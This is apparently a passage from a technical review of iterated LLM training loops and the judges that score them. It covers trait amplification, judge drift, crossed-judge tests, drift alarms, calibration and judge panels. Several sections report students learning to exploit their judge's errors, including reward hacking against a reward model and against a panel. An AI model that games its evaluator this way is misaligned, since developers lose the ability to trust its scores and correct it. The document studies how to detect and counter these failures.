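Number lists leave unusually little room to express a trait. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) used text that could express it openly. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. They gave each Qwen3 or Llama 3 model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they call "bliss". Each model then wrote either answers to people asking for advice or free-standing documents, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the starting model on that text.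 GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait on a 100-point scale.

Most traits faded or stayed about the same. With enough data, the mystical tone lasted at least 20 rounds without getting stronger. A trait counted as amplified if, in round four or later, its score was at least 15 points above that of the first trained model. This happened in 12 of 270 chains trained on documents.

Amplification was also hard to repeat. One chain became more superstitious when its first model had trained on 24 examples, but with 26 examples the trait nearly vanished by round six. The researchers reran cases of amplification in chains trained on answers, using new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of the 170 runs that kept the original first model, and in 1 of the 170 that retrained it. When traits grew, the writing usually deteriorated, and the most superstitious model ended up producing mostly lucky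 emojis.

The results were different when the researchers used DPO and started each model from its predecessor's weights. Every preference pair used the latest model's answer as the preferred one and the original model's answer as the rejected one. Superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew in most of these runs, sometimes to the top of the scale, while the text often stayed fairly coherent. Misanthropy grew moderately, and the tendency to give harmful advice hardly grew.

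When each round restarted from the original model with the same kind of pairs, the growth mostly disappeared. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with large datasets, and its growth stopped after the second round. Inheriting weights was not enough to cause growth on its own either, since a model that kept training on its own documents showed no significant amplification. Each round of the DPO runs also updated the reference model, and the design doesn't separate the effect of that update from the effect of inheriting the weights.

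The tests were small, with 12 questions per trait and at most a few hundred preference pairs per round in the main DPO runs. No judge read the answers, because the newer answer always won by rule. Roe and colleagues intended this rule to represent users who keep preferring the latest model's style.

### What a judge can renew

When a chain of models only copies data, nothing restores what copying loses, but a judge that favours a trait can restore some of it every round. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyses loops of this kind with two selectors whose preferences are fixed, a developer who picks training data and a public that picks which outputs to share. If both like the same outputs best, all others disappear exponentially fast. If their favourites only partly overlap, only the outputs that both favour survive.

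The paper concludes that when the developer and the public have no favourites in common, the developer decides which outputs survive and the public chooses among those. This conclusion is less secure because, with many candidates per choice, the reweighting formula multiplies the effects of the two selections. If both selections shape the next training set, their order should hardly matter, and the outputs with the highest combined reward should survive.

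In a test of the loop on GPT-2, the trait was response length. When the loop started from encyclopedia sentences and both selectors preferred exactly four words, the average length reached four words within ten rounds. The results for selectors with differing preferences are hard to interpret because the paper's text and figure give different target lengths.

A simple model shows how strong a preference has to be to offset the loss from copying. Suppose a share $p$ of answers shows a trait, the judge passes those answers $w$ times as often as others, and imitation then preserves a fraction $\lambda$ of the trait. The next generation's share is

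$$p'=\lambda\,\frac{wp}{1+(w-1)p}$$

If $\lambda w$ is 1 or less, the trait fades despite the judge. Otherwise it settles at

$$p^*=\frac{\lambda w-1}{w-1}$$

With $\lambda=0.9$, close to the average in the owl chains after the first step, the trait still dies out if the judge passes answers with the trait 10% more often than answers without it. If the judge passes them 20% more often, the trait levels off at 40% of answers, and if it passes them 50% more often, at 70%.

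The experiments fit this picture, but the comparison is an inference across studies with different models, traits and training methods.

| Chain | Selection in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owl preference, fresh copies (Vo and colleagues) | Format of the lists only | Fell from 100% to 21% in ten generations |
| Traits in answers or documents, fresh copies (Roe and colleagues) | None | Mostly faded or held steady |
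| DPO, fresh copies (Roe and colleagues) | Newest model's answer wins | Mostly held steady |
| DPO, inherited weights (Roe and colleagues) | Newest model's answer wins | Grew, by amounts that varied with the trait |
| Response length (Falahati and colleagues) | Same target length every round | Reached the target within ten rounds |

The two DPO rows show that renewing a preference does not always strengthen a trait. If every student starts from the original model, each one has to learn the whole trait from scratch and may get no further than its predecessor.

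In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared chains with and without a judge, though they studied a property of language rather than a personality trait. They trained fresh copies of LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations and measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, this measure rose to 0.47 by generation three, then fell to 0.31 by generation ten. Keeping a random 70% of the passages did not prevent the decline. The structure lasted only when a larger model kept the 70% that scored best on tests of whether a reader could recover the meaning.

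A judge can only renew or remove a trait that affects its scores. In the owl chains, a judge that checked the format of the number lists would not have selected for or against owls. If it had read the students' answers without the system prompt, it would have found almost no mentions of owls to penalize.

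## What keeps a loop anchored, and how is drift detected?

When both the judge and the student have changed, either change could have raised the scores. A developer who has kept the old judge and the old outputs can find out by having both judges score both sets of outputs. The table shows invented averages from such a crossed-judge test, on a five-point scale, with human ratings for comparison.

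| | Old outputs | New outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| New judge | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Human raters | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The loop's own records show a rise of 1.1, from 3.6 to 4.7. If $s_j(o)$ is the average score that judge $j$ gives to outputs $o$, the rise splits into two parts:

$$s_{\text{new}}(\text{new})-s_{\text{old}}(\text{old})=\big[s_{\text{new}}(\text{new})-s_{\text{old}}(\text{new})\big]+\big[s_{\text{old}}(\text{new})-s_{\text{old}}(\text{old})\big]$$

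The two judges' scores for the same new outputs differ by 0.7, which is scale drift. The other 0.4 is how much higher the old judge scores the new outputs than the old ones. Human ratings rose by only 0.1, so the remaining 0.3 suggests that the student has learned to exploit the old judge's mistakes.

The new judge scores the old outputs 0.5 higher than the old judge does, and the new outputs 0.7 higher. It is therefore more lenient in general, and especially lenient toward the new student's outputs. In self-rewarding training, where the judge and student share weights, that extra 0.2 would be a warning sign.

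### What both judges miss

Without the human ratings, the test can't detect an error that both judges share. If both overrate confident answers and the student becomes more confident, the old judge's 0.4 looks like real progress. Kaplan argues that a fixed judge's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, unless the change falls within the judge's blind spots. That exception matters in a training loop because training moves the student towards whatever the judge overrates.

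A judge from another company is only a partial substitute for human raters. Hossain and colleagues compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on a standard test of judging. Each model was right on 91 to 93% of pairs, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

### An alarm for a changing judge

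The closest published version of the crossed-judge test monitors AI products rather than training loops. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had the current judge repeatedly score a fixed set of answers that people had already rated. Changes in the product can't affect these answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings shifts, the judge must have changed.

Checking such a gap after every new score creates a statistical problem, since an ordinary test repeated often enough will eventually raise a false alarm. Li's method instead places a series of imaginary bets that the judge has changed. Let $g_i$ be the gap on the $i$th re-scored answer, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $q_0$ the original judge's average gap. A gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the judge has become harsher has, after $n$ answers,

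$$W_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big[1+\lambda_i\,(q_0-g_i)\big]$$

where the gambler chooses the stake $\lambda_i$ before seeing answer $i$. If the judge has not changed, each factor averages 1, and the chance that the winnings ever reach $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however often anyone checks. With five scoring criteria and bets in both directions, ten gamblers play at once, so an overall false-alarm rate of 10% requires a threshold of $10/0.1=100$.

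Li tested this on a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 human-rated answers and a re-scoring every fifth step, the alarm detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 rated answers and a re-scoring every twentieth step, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When nothing had changed, repeating a standard test after every score gave false alarms in 75% of the chatbot runs and 67% of the summary runs. All the runs reused the same two datasets, so they test the alarm more thoroughly than they cover different kinds of judge change.

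The full system also monitors the product and must determine whether a fall in scores comes from the product or the judge. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the system correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 chatbot runs and in every summary run. Running the system cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything.

In a training loop, the fixed answers correspond to the old outputs in the invented table, so they would reveal the general drift of 0.5 but not the extra 0.2 for the new student. To detect that extra drift, developers would need to add new outputs, with new human ratings, as the student changes.

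### When the average hides the change

A judge can also change in ways that barely affect its average score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The table gives the average shift in standard deviations and how much of the top-scoring 30% changed.

| Change of judge | Average shift | Change in the top 30% | Pairs of proposals with tied scores |
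|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Some of this turnover is random, since the same judge also picks somewhat different proposals when it scores them again. The new versions added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Gemma's average shift was small enough to be chance, but it hid large changes in opposite directions. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still described each one's particular defects.

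Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a small set of examples of known quality. If more than half of the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates good examples from bad ones, developers should not use it. If it ranks the examples differently from the old judge, and the difference is larger than repeated scoring would explain, they should rescore their data or keep the old judge. If its scores are only higher or lower overall, they can adjust them.

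They chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried them on two further changes of judge, and the thresholds gave sensible diagnoses. But the small set can understate how much a change of judge alters decisions. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of decisions at the cut-off changed in the small set and 33% in a larger one. Adjusting the scores reduced the 33% to 19%.

### Ranking within each round

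As in the earlier example of a lenient judge, using only relative scores within each round cancels a uniform rise in leniency. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, include a short proof that standardising the scores also cancels a stretching of the scale. Suppose a new judge turns every score $r$ into $ar+b$, with $a$ positive. The mean $\mu$ becomes $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ becomes $a\sigma$, so

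$$\frac{(ar+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

and the change disappears.

Ranking can't restore the order of answers if the new judge has changed it, as happened with Gemma, or separate answers that all get the same score, as happened with Mistral. It also hides whether the outputs are improving from one round to the next, so developers who train on ranks need to keep the raw scores for the crossed-judge test.

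### Fresh labels in every round

Exploitation needs a different remedy, because the judge ranks the answers in the wrong order. One option is to collect new labels on the latest student's outputs and retrain the judge on them. Wolf and colleagues tested this over four rounds of RLHF. Their student had 410 million parameters and most of their judges had 70 million. In each round, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human raters, to label pairs of the latest student's answers to 1,000 prompts. They then trained a new judge on those labels and trained the student against it for 6,000 steps.

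In the first round, the student exploited its judge. Training moved the student so far from its starting point that its simulated human score fell below zero, and then kept moving it further. By the fourth round, the judge's scores were much closer to the simulated human scores, which stayed positive even for students that had moved just as far. Gains became small after three rounds for most methods, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

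Training each judge on the labels from all rounds worked best, though it used more labels each time. Judges trained only on the newest labels also did much better than the first judge, which was trained on the same number of labels. This suggests that labeling the student's current outputs helps, although that comparison had only four runs instead of the usual eight. Averaging the scores of all past judges was no better than using the latest judge alone.

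The student's starting point also mattered. Restarting from the original model in every round was the most reliable option, although it discards what the student learned and limits how far it can improve. When the student instead continued from its previous version, it exploited the judge again in the second round and did not recover, and its average simulated human score was no higher than zero in the last two rounds. Starting each student partway between its predecessor's initial and final weights led to steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs.

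Wolf and colleagues' "gold" standard is a model that stands in for real raters and makes its own mistakes. The experiment tests whether fresh labels stop a student from exploiting errors that the judge makes but the labeller does not. If real raters also like confident wrong answers, retraining the judge on their labels would preserve that mistake.

### Calibrated rewards

A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it rates 80% likely to be correct are correct 80% of the time. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested whether such a judge can replace an answer key in mathematics. They work at FuturixAI, the company that built the judge.

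The judge has about 26 billion parameters and sees the problem and the student's answer, but not the correct answer. It gives a probability $p$ that the answer is right, averaged over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect". The researchers then correct this probability with two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$r=\sigma\left(a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right)$$

Fitting $a$ and $b$ on 1,024 labelled answers from other models gave $a=1.04$ and $b=-0.56$, so a stated confidence of 80% becomes a reward of 0.71.

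The student, Qwen3-1.7B, trained with a version of GRPO for 100 steps. Its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when it trained with the answer key and 72.8% with random rewards. The judge stayed reasonably well calibrated as the student changed. Its stated probabilities differed from the true rates by 0.074 on average, and the average reward it gave never exceeded the student's true accuracy.

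These results are weaker evidence about calibration than the paper's title suggests, because no student was trained on the uncorrected probabilities. In the nearest comparison, the judge was a model of similar size with the same two-number correction, but without FuturixAI's special training. Its calibration error on the student's answers was almost twice as large, at 0.141, yet its student reached 75.5%, and the difference between the two students' scores could be chance. The correction also never changes the order of the judge's scores, so it can't help if the judge scores a persuasive wrong answer above a right one.

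A judge's calibration can become outdated when the tasks change. When the student trained only on problems that it usually failed, the judge's average reward was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were right. The student reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating the judge with about 100 labelled hard answers. In a separate test on code, 100 new labels reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. The training results come from single runs in mathematics with a judge far larger than the student, so they don't show whether a self-rewarding model could stay calibrated over several generations.

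### Telling the judge which round it is scoring

As training makes outputs more alike, a judge may stop distinguishing between them. *HPSv3++* (2026) addresses this for image generators with a reward model that takes the current stage of training as an extra input and estimates from each image how capable the generator is. During training, the spread of scores within a group of images fell from 1.07 to 0.82 under the older reward model, HPSv3, but rose from 1.23 to 2.67 under HPSv3++.

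A wider spread of scores does not prove better judgement, because the training of HPSv3++ directly rewarded spread, especially at later stages. When the researchers kept the images the same and changed only the input for the training stage, setting it to a later one, the spread increased in 98.3% of groups. Stretching the scores evenly makes no difference to a student trained with GRPO, so the stage input helps only if it puts the images in a better order or separates images that would otherwise tie.

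Twelve raters compared images for 100 prompts from two generators trained in the same way but with different reward models. They preferred the generator trained with HPSv3++ 77.5% of the time. But HPSv3++ also had a newer base model and about 212,000 new human-labelled pairs. A single phase of its training introduced the stage of training, the estimate of the generator's capability and a large set of unlabelled images, so the benefit of the round signal alone is unknown.

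### How much does a panel of judges help?

Guidelines such as *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) recommend using several judges, partly to reduce each one's preference for its own model family. This helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of short texts were related, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human answers per question. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, by the same formula that reduced ten judges to about 3.5.

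The majority vote of the panel's nine judges was right 72.0% of the time on the main dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the panel was 6.5 and 2.5 points worse than the best judge. When all nine agreed on the main dataset, they were still wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. A developer needs some human labels to identify the best single judge, so a panel is still a reasonable choice without them.

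Mixing different kinds of judge helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading commercial ones, the panel went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and its accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three best commercial judges alone reached 93.3%, so a more varied panel is not always more accurate.

Panels can also mislead developers who use them to detect drift. In up to 28% of comparisons, a test that treated every vote as separate evidence found a significant difference between two sets of answers, but a test that counted each pair of answers once did not.

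### Re-certifying the judge

A test of a judge against human ratings covers only the outputs that people rated. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay about search and retrieval systems, explains how such a test can lose its value. People first confirm that the judge's scores match human ratings of current systems. Developers then use the judge to improve those systems, which often makes them better by human standards too. But the judge is now scoring systems that favor the same results it does, and the original test included no such systems. In the extreme case, if we define the relevant documents as one search method's own first 20 results, that method gets a perfect score.

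The essay recommends comparing the judge with new human judgements on current outputs in every cycle. It argues that developers can train a system against any automatic safeguard, including a panel or a judge from another family. Zhou's student model learned to satisfy a whole panel of judges. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) cites research by Clarke and Dietz in which UMBRELA, an automatic judge of search results, became unreliable when the systems it judged used UMBRELA's signal. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes regular human checks for a recommendation system. At each major update, experts label recent outputs, and the developers retrain the judge if its agreement with the experts has fallen substantially.

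The essay also says that human judgement can't become a reusable part of the system, but this is true only of new judgements. Once developers train the next judge on human labels, as Wolf and colleagues did with simulated ones, those labels are part of the loop and no longer provide an independent check. Developers therefore need to keep some of each cycle's labels out of training.

The cost depends on how small a problem the developer wants to detect. Kaplan's rule of thumb is that a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 standard errors. Suppose the difference between the judge's score and a human rating varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of one mark. To detect the discrepancy of 0.3 in the invented example, a developer needs

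$$n=2\left(\frac{2.8}{0.3}\right)^2\approx174$$

rated answers from the old student and as many from the new one. If the old ones have ratings from the previous cycle, each cycle takes about 174 new ratings. Detecting a discrepancy half as large takes four times as many, about 700, and checking several kinds of task separately multiplies the number again.

Judge scores can replace some of these human ratings. But Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the student, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit applies to self-rewarding models because the same model is both judge and student.

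### Which remedy fits which failure?

The table also includes three remedies from earlier sections: answer-first judging, reference data and alternating preferences. It leaves out round-aware rewards because *HPSv3++* did not test the round signal separately.

| Failure | Remedy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scale drift that keeps the order of answers | Rank or standardise scores within each round | Can't separate tied answers |
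| New judge orders answers differently | Rescore the data or keep the old judge | Needs outside labels to show which judge is right |
| Exploitation | Fresh labels and a restart from the base model, or answer-first judging if the judge can solve the task | Some exploitation remains |
| Overconfident judge | Calibrate on labelled answers | Becomes outdated when the tasks change |
| Mistakes specific to one judge | Panel of judges with different errors | Shared mistakes remain |
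| Mistakes that judge and student share | New human judgements or executed tests | Cost, and human raters' own biases |
| Homogenisation | Reference data or alternating preferences | Reference data also holds back real improvement |
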